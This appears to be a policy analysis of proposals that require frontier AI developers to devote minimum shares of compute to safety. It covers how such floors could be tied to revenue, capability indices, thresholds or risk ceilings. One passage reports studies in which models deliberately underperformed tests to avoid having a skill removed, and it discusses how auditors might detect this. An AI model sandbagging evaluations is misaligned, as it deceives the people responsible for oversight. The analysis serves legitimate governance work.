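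The third category is research done through customer accounts. A developer's staff or partners could use a model as ordinary customers and bring the results back to the company. When the model runs on the developer's own chips, the computing still counts toward the developer's total, so the practice doesn't affect a floor on total compute, though it would defeat a cap on capability research. When the model is a rival's, the computing happens on the rival's chips and doesn't count toward the developer's total.

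Larsen and Dean's logs would help with the first case by recording which account ran each job and whether its output went into training. The logs would be less useful where customers have a right to have their data deleted, because there would be no transcript to read. For the second case, an auditor could look at what the developer pays other AI companies and add an estimate of the computing those payments covered to the developer's total.

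Larsen and Dean also want each report to state that the company does no capability research on outside compute and hasn't misclassified any. They would first put the reports in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later move them to filings that carry heavier penalties, such as financial disclosures. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them. But a chief executive who is liable for a false report has a good reason to order an internal check before signing it.

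### California's proposed reports

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would make much of this law in California. Its monthly reports would show how a developer splits its computing resources among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal. Focal News reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs.

Companies would have to report every month, but a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation would apply only if the Governor's Office of Emergency Services later set one. The office could also limit compute and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. A year of monthly reports would help it choose a realistic minimum. But companies would have a reason to report low safety shares before the minimum took effect, because they could later meet it by reclassifying work they already did.

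Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring the bill. Data Governance Signal lists it as a "Proposal", introduced on 7 December 2026 and not yet considered by the 2027–28 legislature. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027.

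## Tying safety duties to measured capability

A developer can use the same amount of compute to build a weak model or a strong one, so some drafters would test models and base the developer's safety duties on the results. They reason that the danger comes from what a model can do. If a model can find unknown flaws in banking software, criminals can use it to rob banks, whether it cost $10 million or $10 billion to build.

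Capability tests also catch models that a count of training operations misses, such as a small distilled model that answers questions as well as a large one. They can also measure the gains from longer reasoning, if testers give the model as much time to reason as users can.

Some officials already plan to use capability to decide which models a policy covers. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US executive order that requires national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. Models that meet a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update the definition regularly.

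Minimum safety requirements that rise gradually with capability need a scale to measure it, rather than a single pass-or-fail threshold. The main candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which borrows from item response theory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this theory comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat exams of different difficulty.

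The calculation estimates a capability, C, for each model. It also estimates a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for each benchmark. The slope describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73 percent, and one 30 points above about 95 percent. The calculation finds every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The launch version of the index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

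Only the gap between C and D affects the formula, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. A law that refers to 205 points therefore relies on Epoch to keep those two scores fixed. Epoch called this only its "rough plan", so the law would need to name a version of the index.

Several leading models now have similar scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) scored Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place. ptd's figure of 169 for GPT-6 Astra dates from November. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have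 since taken the lead, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

A model's score can change because Epoch recalculates the index as new test results arrive. Under a rule that adds half a percentage point to the floor for each ECI point, a three-point revision would change the duty of a developer with 400,000 chips by 6,000 chips. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better estimates of each score's uncertainty. A regulator could set the floor using the upper end of each score's uncertainty range. Developers would then want outsiders to run more tests, because more data usually narrows the range.

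The choice of benchmarks can change which company owes more. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three, 164 to 167, on software engineering. At the same slope of half a percentage point per index point, Anthropic's rate would be one percentage point below OpenAI's under the general index and 1.5 points above it under the software index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes these narrower scores, including one for cybersecurity. A regulator worried about hacking would probably do better to use the cybersecurity score, though a floor based on it would miss a model that was dangerous mainly in biology.

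### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and running the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the humans took. If the curve crosses 50 percent at tasks that take people two hours, the model's 50 percent time horizon is two hours.

METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. If that relationship still holds, GPT-6 Astra's score of 169, which is 19 points above GPT-5's, would imply a horizon about fourteen times as long, or about 32 hours. Testing this estimate directly would require tasks at least that long, and people would have to spend most of a working week on each.

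Hours are easier to understand than ECI points, but they depend on how task times are calculated. When several people complete a task, METR combines their times with a geometric mean. For times of one hour and four hours, that gives two hours, while an ordinary average gives two and a half. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* estimates that ordinary averages would raise task times by about 25 percent overall. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them would make the measured times longer.

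Kwa warns that a horizon of two hours doesn't mean people can hand every two-hour task to the model. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98 percent, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can do. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability because it uses more data of more varied kinds. The time horizon mainly reflects reliable work on longer programming tasks. That narrower focus may suit a rule about AI that automates AI research, because long programming tasks are a large part of that research.

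### A minimum that officials adjust

In their August proposal for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues combine the 25 percent minimum for published safety research with a 70 percent minimum for serving outside customers. A developer with 400,000 chips would have to use at least 280,000 for customers and 100,000 for safety, leaving at most 20,000 for everything else, including training its next model.

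Officials would begin with a safety share of perhaps 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on making models more capable. Companies could get advance approval to keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions in particular cases. Officials would adjust these terms until the research improved safety without advancing capability much, and then raise the share to something like 25 percent.

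Under this scheme, officials would measure the capabilities of developers' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was faster or slower than they wanted, much as a central bank changes interest rates in response to inflation. They might use the ECI with some private tests added, or a similar index that focuses on risky abilities such as automating AI research. No formula connects the score to the shares, so companies couldn't calculate next year's duty in advance. The officials would need enough independence to raise the floor even when every company objected.

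Lifland and colleagues are least sure of the publication rule. If companies must publish everything, they may keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, and the research will then reveal less about their strongest models. As an alternative, they suggest letting companies keep the safety work private, having auditors estimate how much it helps the companies' other research, and adjusting the floor accordingly.

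To estimate the effect of the full shares, they assume that published safety work speeds up capability research as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which gives capability research the equivalent of 10 percent. In Gan's model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so a drop from 50 percent to 10 percent cuts the pace to about 45 percent of its previous level.

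Lifland and colleagues see a drawback in keeping the shares constant, because most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with the safety research. This is an argument for a floor that rises with capability. Similarly, the Institute for Progress proposes that once automated AI research crosses a dangerous threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources into safety or into wider use of existing AI.

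### A quarter of compute by 205 points

The November proposal from ptd sets a score of 205 ECI points for its 25 percent share. The percentage comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety makes up at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, and is the midpoint of that range.

The score comes from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and that from the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. GPT-6 Astra, at 169 points, was the strongest public model at the time of the hack. If danger doubles every 5 points, the rest is arithmetic:

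205 − 169 = 36 points, and 2^(36/5) = 2^7.2 ≈ 147

Multiplying the hack's damage by 147 gives $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure. So at a score of roughly 205, an AI attack might do as much damage as the worst nuclear accident.

ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it more than on anything else.

| ECI points per doubling of danger | Danger at 205, compared with 169 | Implied damage |
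|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 times | $1.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion |
| 5 | 147 times | $440 billion to $880 billion |
| 7 | 35 times | $106 billion to $212 billion |
| 10 | 12 times | $36 billion to $73 billion |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the 5-point figure as a rough correspondence between the ECI and the time horizon when the index launched. The best models then scored about 150, and the correspondence may not hold at 205. It was imperfect even at launch. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight-line fit between capability and time horizon had a test R² of 0.753, which means that capability accounted for about three quarters of the variation in time horizon. Few models had both scores.

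Doubling the length of task a model can complete could more than double the danger or barely change it. Danger might rise slowly for years and then jump when a model can complete the last difficult stage of an attack. The danger also depends on defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

A single hack is also a weak starting point, because the loss depended on how much money Binance held and how well the exchange protected it. The calculation pairs the hack with the strongest model available, though weaker ones existed too. If a model scoring 150 was enough for that attack, the same arithmetic puts Chernobyl-sized damage at 186 points, only 17 above GPT-6 Astra's score.

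The nuclear percentage measures something different from a share of compute. Capital spending buys pumps, concrete and backup power that engineers already know how to build, while a quarter of a developer's chips goes to research that may not find a solution. Also, one of ptd's two cost sources is a survey of companies designing small modern reactors, but the $700 billion figure comes from a large Soviet reactor of an older design.

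The arithmetic doesn't show that a floor of 25 percent at 205 points is enough, and ptd agrees that it obviously isn't, though none of this makes it a bad commitment. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything at about 210 points, so the floor would reach 25 percent just before that. ptd defends the commitment on political grounds, arguing that companies might accept a specific, moderate promise and that keeping it would prepare them for stricter ones.

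### Capability levels in company policies

Developers already tie duties to capability in their own safety policies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without safeguards (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover similar dangers, chiefly cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that act without human control.

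OpenAI's policy, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" in each area of danger. Anthropic's 2024 policy used numbered AI Safety Levels and required stronger security and stricter controls on use for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon.

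Painter (2025) describes these levels as conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. They specify which protections a company must have, but not how much it should spend on them. This approach suits specific dangers. For example, a model that can help make a pathogen needs a filter that blocks the relevant requests, and a company doesn't provide that filter by devoting 25 percent of its chips to other safety research.

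A regulator could use the levels to set a floor, for example by raising it from 5 to 10 percent when a model first reaches High in any area. But each company defines its own levels and usually decides when a model has reached them, so a company that quickly admitted its model was dangerous would owe more than a rival that waited for better evidence. The advantage of the ECI is that everyone uses the same scale, though what it measures is less closely related to the danger.

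*Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy on METR's site, connects the two approaches. A developer checks that its models score below certain limits on ordinary benchmarks, and stricter measures apply once a model exceeds them. The limits are deliberately low because simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities. The developer also forecasts how much training compute would take a model past the limits. Such forecasts could help with any capability floor, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A company that expected its next model to score 10 points higher could start moving chips to safety work while the model was still in training.

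### What a score can miss

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks. In the ECI formula with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50 to 52 percent adds less than one point of capability, while a rise from 95 to 97 percent adds more than five. Near full marks, a few badly written questions can therefore produce the gap that counts as a doubling of danger under ptd. Epoch reduces this problem by adding harder benchmarks and linking them to the old ones, so the index depends on a steady supply of difficult tests.

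The tests are often poor. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks Epoch had recently examined, it verified one, graded three as flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

People also disagree about what a high score shows. Hong gave six models realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A sceptic can take this as evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful models are, and presumably how dangerous. But a model that can't write a good research article may still be very good at breaking into computers, where it can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

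Weak testing lowers a strong model's score. Bringing out a model's full ability, which testers call "elicitation", includes writing good instructions, giving the model suitable tools and letting it reason for long enough. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a benchmark after a quick test and 80 percent with proper tools. At a slope of 0.1, the difference is nearly 10 points of capability. If quick testing lowered the whole index by that much, a developer with 400,000 chips would owe almost 20,000 fewer chips.

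Finally, the strongest models may have no public score. Developers use new models internally before they release them, and the risk that AI research runs out of control starts with that internal use. A floor based only on released models would also give developers a reason to delay release. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have auditors see results for internal models too. Companies can produce such results. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, so a regulator couldn't simply copy them into the formula.

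### When a low score saves money

Developers usually want high scores because scores help sell models, so they choose flattering tests and give their models every advantage. A floor that rises with capability reverses part of this incentive. If the floor rises by half a percentage point per ECI point, a developer with 400,000 chips would owe another 2,000 for each extra point. Renting those 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $35 million a year.

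When a model is on sale, the company's incentives to overstate the model's abilities to customers and understate them to regulators check each other. The company can't easily advertise the model as excellent at programming while reporting that it is mediocre, and a regulator could settle the matter by using the highest score anyone has published. This check is missing for internal models and for abilities that customers don't ask about, such as knowledge of pathogens.

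Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and either the developer or the model can cause it. In 2024 researchers showed that a developer can make a model do badly on questions about dangerous subjects without lowering its scores on ordinary tests. That December the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that several leading models did worse on arithmetic problems when they had information that a high score would lead their developers to remove the skill. These situations were artificial, so the results show that models can sandbag but not how often they do so in real safety tests. A developer needs no new technology to sandbag, as carmakers showed by cheating on emissions tests.

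Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect sandbagging on tests of AI research. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks. If a little training produces a very large improvement, the model probably had the ability already. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that someone had trained a model to underperform.

Private tests would help with both kinds of score manipulation, because a company can't prepare a model for questions it hasn't seen. But if the model runs on the company's own servers, staff can read the questions, so testers would have to use a protected machine or keep writing new questions.

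Outside testers can bring their own tools and have no reason to prefer a low score, but they depend on companies for access. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's site objected that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it and withdraw once they would restrict its training. Another contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of entry. A capability floor would need the same kind of right, since the companies with the most to hide would be the first to withdraw.

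Penalties could discourage careless testing. Suppose a developer reports a score of 180, and outside testers get 190 from the same model six months later. The developer owed another 20,000 chips for those six months, or about 88 million chip-hours. The regulator could require it to make up the whole amount, plus a surcharge. The rule should exempt increases that come from techniques nobody knew when the first test was run, since users often find new ways to get more from a model.

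All of these replies depend on good tests. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on capability evaluations, warned that they were not on track for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

### Whether a rising floor comes too late

A capability floor requires the most safety work when models are most dangerous, but research takes time to produce results. A developer that trains a model far stronger than the last one must devote a larger share to safety only once the model is trained, when the safety methods it needs should already exist.

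Legislation may also be slow. One reader on the AI Futures Project's site estimated that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, while the project's median forecasts in August for AI that fully automates programming fell between 2027 and 2030. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, but a law written that quickly would probably not contain a careful method for scoring models.

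Gan's 18-month scenario, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts, shows how much the delay might cost. At the start, capability research has 50 percent of a lab's compute, safety has 5 percent and customers have 45 percent. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and that knowledge reduces all later danger:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%))

danger = danger without safety research × e^(−knowledge)

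At a 5 percent share, the lab learns enough to halve the danger about every eight months, compared with a little over five months at 20 percent. Quadrupling the compute doesn't quadruple the learning, partly because half of what a lab learns at the 5 percent share comes from work that needs no dedicated chips, such as studying models already in use.

These equations make it possible to test the timing of ptd's commitment. The leading ECI score rose from about 150 to 169 in a little over a year. At that pace, the last five points before 210 would take three to four months. Raising safety from 5 to 25 percent for only that period would leave the danger at the end about a sixth lower than it would otherwise be. Making the same change at the start of Gan's 18 months would leave it more than three-fifths lower. If progress speeds up as AI takes over the research, the last five points will pass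 faster and the late increase will achieve even less.

When the extra safety compute comes from customers, Gan's best plan is front-loaded, partly because customers lose less early on, when models are weaker and each unit of computing is worth less to them. Customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. That limit is for the case in which the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In a milder case, front-loading lowers it from 25 to 14 percent. Letting the lab cut capability research too lowers the final probability in either case by less than one additional percentage point.

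Gan took two assumptions from the AI Futures Project's worked example, the 75 percent and a judgment about how much a pause would help, and derived the rate of learning from the second. The model treats catastrophe as the loss of human control over AI and assumes that what researchers learn from weaker models works equally well on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless with each new generation, early work would be worth much less.

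Gan's baseline also assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive by the end but does not help safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect capable AI to help with safety research, which is why they want the extra time late. Gan acknowledges that the case for front-loading can fail if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough. The better timing depends on whether AI systems become good safety researchers before they become hard to control, and on whether people can trust their work.

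A floor that starts high and stays there could cover both possibilities. A capability score would then decide only when the floor starts, and regulators could set the trigger well below the level they fear. Using a fixed start date instead would remove the incentive to stop just short of the trigger. Larsen and Dean, for example, model a 15 percent cap on capability research that begins in January 2027 regardless of capability scores. They roughly estimate that it would delay the rapid progress they expect from automated AI research by a year.

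## Using several measures together

A capability score indicates danger better than revenue or training compute does, but it becomes available later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Many proposals therefore combine several measures, though they differ on how.

### One measure after another

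Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that cost little to comply with, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, while a measure that tracks risk closely can justify costlier ones. Regulators would therefore use compute to select the models to examine, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. Other regulators already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, identifies online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users and then requires them to assess the risks they create.

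Koessler and colleagues add risk estimates, mainly to choose the capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI leads to a biological attack of a certain size. Assessors trace the steps from a model's answers to an attack and estimate how much more likely the attack becomes at each level of the model's biological skill. If the estimated risk passes the limit once a model can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes, that skill becomes the threshold. Testers then only have to check each model for that skill, and nobody has to make a new risk estimate each time.

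The order also depends on when each number becomes available.

| Stage | What a regulator can know | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Last year's revenue and research spending, planned training compute | Notification, security, a provisional safety share |
| During training | Training compute and total compute used so far, early test results | More tests, a change in the provisional share |
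| After testing | Measured capability | Safeguards, a revised safety share |
| After sales begin | Revenue and number of users | Monitoring for misuse, repeated tests |

Revenue and research spending are available first only because they describe the previous year. They indicate a company's size but don't measure anything about the model it is about to build.

A provisional share, adjusted after the model is tested, would deal with part of the timing problem. Suppose a developer with 400,000 chips plans a training run of 10^27 operations, and the rule requires it to move 15 percent of its chips, or 60,000, to safety work when the run starts. The share then drops to 10 percent if the finished model is weaker than expected, or rises to 25 percent if it is stronger. Heim and Koessler also accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers can drop them when tests show they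 were unnecessary. But because the test result would decide whether the developer must commit 40,000 chips or 100,000, the developer would still have reason to make the model underperform on the test.

The larger weakness is that a capable model trained with little compute never triggers the tests. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a pre-screen, but objects that they miss a whole class of highly capable systems and don't cover anything that happens after training. Repeated tests after release would help with models that are already covered, but to cover the others, a regulator needs a criterion that doesn't depend on compute.

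*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for pausing AI development, keeps compute as the trigger because tests can miss failures nobody has thought to look for. It instead uses test results to adjust the compute threshold. For instance, if models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now match what took 10^26 a year ago, the regulator could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25. A company's obligations then don't depend directly on its own score, so it has less incentive to sandbag. The adjustment would still come too late for the first dangerous model trained with compute below the threshold.

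### "And", "or" and "the larger of"

A rule can also combine several measures. The table compares three ways of combining them, using three hypothetical developers: a company with large sales and modest models, a laboratory with a strong model and no revenue, and a small firm that distilled its model from a stronger one.

| | Large seller | Laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | None | $30 million |
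| Annual cost of computing | $1 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Training compute of its best model | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 |
| ECI score of its best model | 145 | 170 | 160 |
| Covered if above 10^26 **and** above $500 million in revenue? | No | No | No |
| Covered if above 10^26 **or** above $500 million in revenue? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Floor: the larger of 5% of revenue and 10% of computing costs | $1 billion | $200 million | $2 million |

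The "and" rule, which California uses for its strictest duties, covers none of the three. It suits lawmakers who mainly want to avoid burdening the wrong companies, but a developer can escape it by lowering whichever number is easier to lower. A company with $10 billion in sales won't give up those sales, but it may be able to train its next model with 9 × 10^25 operations and make up the difference by having the model reason for longer.

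To escape the "or" rule, a developer has to get below both thresholds, which is much harder than getting below one. Escaping through false reporting is harder too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that American, European and British oversight all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. A company could escape an "and" rule by reporting one false compute figure, but its audited revenue would still bring it under an "or" rule. However, the "or" rule also covers the large seller, whose models may be no more dangerous than those anyone can download. Such companies would lobby for exemptions, and some would have a good case.

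Neither rule covers the small firm, although its model is nearly as strong as the laboratory's. Adding "or an ECI score above 155" would cover it, but someone would then have to test many small firms' models to find the few that qualify. Even with this addition, the rules would miss some dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

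When a rule sets amounts, taking the larger of two floors works like "or." Every developer owes something, and the second floor limits what a developer can gain by manipulating the first. If the large seller reports less revenue, its floor falls only until reported revenue reaches $2 billion. Both calculations then give $100 million, and hiding more revenue saves nothing. Bank capital rules use a similar backstop. If the rule took the smaller of the two floors instead, the laboratory would owe nothing.

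The larger floor isn't necessarily the better one, though. The large seller owes five times as much as the laboratory because it sells more, and the small firm's $2 million would barely pay for a few researchers. Combining revenue with computing costs makes a company's size harder to fake, but size still doesn't measure danger. It would make more sense to let size set the base and a capability score set the rate. At 5 percent of computing costs for a score of 145, 15 percent for 160 and 25 percent for 170, the three would owe $50 million, $3 million and $500 million. The small firm's bill stays low because its computing costs are low, so it would also need specific safeguards that don't depend on a percentage.

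### Letting officials change the number

Any of these rules will go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a metric that works today "may not work as well a year from now." Lawmakers can set a fixed threshold and let officials revise it, as the EU lets the European Commission do with its compute threshold, or set one that adjusts automatically.

Revising a rule can be slow. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's site pointed out that an American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which takes 12 to 24 months. The reader added that a judge can then suspend the rule. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow between fourfold and sixteenfold in those 12 to 24 months.

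Lobbying is harder to measure, but the incentive to lobby can be calculated. Suppose a 5 percent floor applies above 10^26 operations, and a developer with 400,000 chips has trained its best model with just over that amount. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would free 20,000 of its chips, worth about $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The company could spend a great deal on lawyers and still save money, while the people who bear the extra risk each have little reason to get involved. A large developer may also press for a low threshold because it would burden smaller rivals.

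Officials also need to know the purpose of the revision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the compute threshold over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* focuses more on rising algorithmic efficiency, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A law that only requires officials to keep the threshold up to date lets them raise or lower it, and lets companies argue for whichever suits them.

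A threshold that adjusts automatically avoids most of this. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. The largest models use about 10^27 operations, so the threshold would be about 10^26. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. That definition would have put the cut-off in November 2026 somewhat above 150 on the ECI scale. Both approaches share a weakness with the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, since a model drops out when its rivals improve. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold.

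Lawmakers could also allow thresholds to move in only one direction. The FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds, for example, could only go up, so any revision to them would cover fewer companies. Lawmakers could also make the compute threshold halve every year unless the agency published reasons to keep it where it was. The rule would then become stricter if the agency did not act.

The required share may need less revision than the coverage test. Gan tested rules with constant shares and found that committing to a share before knowing how the safety technology will turn out has only a small downside, unless safety work also makes models more capable. That exception could easily apply, since much safety research improves both safety and capability.

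### A limit on risk itself

All these combinations approximate risk, so a government could instead limit risk itself and let developers work out how to stay below the limit. Lifland and colleagues put this last in a sequence of four options because it needs the most preparation. The government could begin by temporarily pausing work on making frontier models more capable, for instance by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. It would then adopt one of two cruder rules: the minimum shares for customers and published safety research, or a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess for the second rule is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Finally, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would enforce a ceiling, for example an existential risk (the risk of human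 extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) of less than 1 percent per month.

They prefer the ceiling mainly for the incentives it creates. Suppose a safer kind of AI algorithm needs ten times as much computing power. Under a compute floor, a company that adopts it gets no credit and falls behind. Under a ceiling, adopting it lowers assessed risk, so companies have a reason to agree to adopt it together. A company with strong evidence of safety could also move ahead and have more time to use capable AI for safety research.

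The ceiling would replace the safety floor with a requirement that labs do whatever it takes to keep risk within the limit. If assessors put a lab's risk at 2 percent a month, the lab would have to halve it before continuing. In Gan's model, risk halves sooner when a larger share of chips goes to safety, so the lab could choose between waiting longer and moving more chips to safety work, and no official would have to set that share.

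A limit of one percent a month is lax, because it adds up to about 11 percent a year. If each of five companies were allowed that much and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45 percent a year. The regulator would therefore have to divide one allowance among them, at roughly 0.2 percent a month each. Koessler and colleagues report that under British nuclear regulation, a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The effort required there depends on what it would achieve, which is close to what a rising safety floor is meant to do with a formula.

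The 1 percent figure was only an example, and a government could set a far lower limit. But the lower the limit, the harder it is to tell whether a company meets it, and the more the result depends on the subjective judgment that Lifland and colleagues warn about.

A calculation in *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the assessor's starting point. The example assumes that favourable evidence has lowered the probability of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to 3 percent, which the paper considers unlikely. Reducing existential risk to 0.25 percent would then require further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. That evidence would change the odds of scheming from 3 to 97 to 3 to 1,261, or about 0.24 percent. An assessor who started at 10 percent and saw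 the same evidence would end at about 0.85 percent. If the limit were 0.5 percent, two assessors who had both done the arithmetic correctly would disagree, with the first approving the system and the second stopping it.

Companies can exploit this room for judgment by looking for optimistic assessors. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators verify the assessments, using more varied outside assessors, and dividing a risk into steps that different people estimate. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how AI changes the chance of getting the idea, while others do the same for acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. No assessor would then control the final figure. But small biases multiply, so if all five estimates are a fifth too low, the combined probability is only about a third of what it should be.

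In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against relying on such assessments now. The paper considers rules under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before using it. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and could end up officially approving dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others. Westover adds that blocking a model only when it becomes dangerous leaves little margin for error, and that someone may already have stolen the method for building it by then.

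The objection about theft applies less to a monthly ceiling on everything a company does, since assessors could count poor security as part of the risk, but the objection about judgment applies just as much. As a stopgap, Westover prefers limits that need no estimate of risk, such as a six-month delay before companies may use new models for AI research, or a cap on the compute used for that research. Lifland and colleagues would also start with crude rules, so they and Westover disagree mostly about how soon risk assessments will be good enough to replace those rules.

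Someone also has to employ the assessors. In other safety-critical industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and carry out inspections, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. AI companies have mostly set their own limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, notes that a private market of assessors would have to start from nothing. It suggests that a government assessor could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs.

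### Two blueprints from August 2026

Two American policy groups published plans in August 2026 that combine measures in different ways. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional approach for AI systems that carry out AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would draft guidelines in advance, covering thresholds for unacceptable risk, the right division of resources between capability research and safety techniques, and how to move researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider the shift of resources that IFP favours, and part of those resources could go to strengthening society's defences.

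IFP doesn't argue that AI research is automated enough to justify such a shift now, and doesn't ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. It wants policies that impose little burden if the danger never appears, don't penalise cautious companies and don't create a regulator that others could misuse. This makes the plan easier to accept, but a company couldn't use it to predict what its obligations will be. IFP would also let companies choose whether to publish their compute breakdowns. If they declined, officials might not know how much computing power was available to move when a threshold was crossed.

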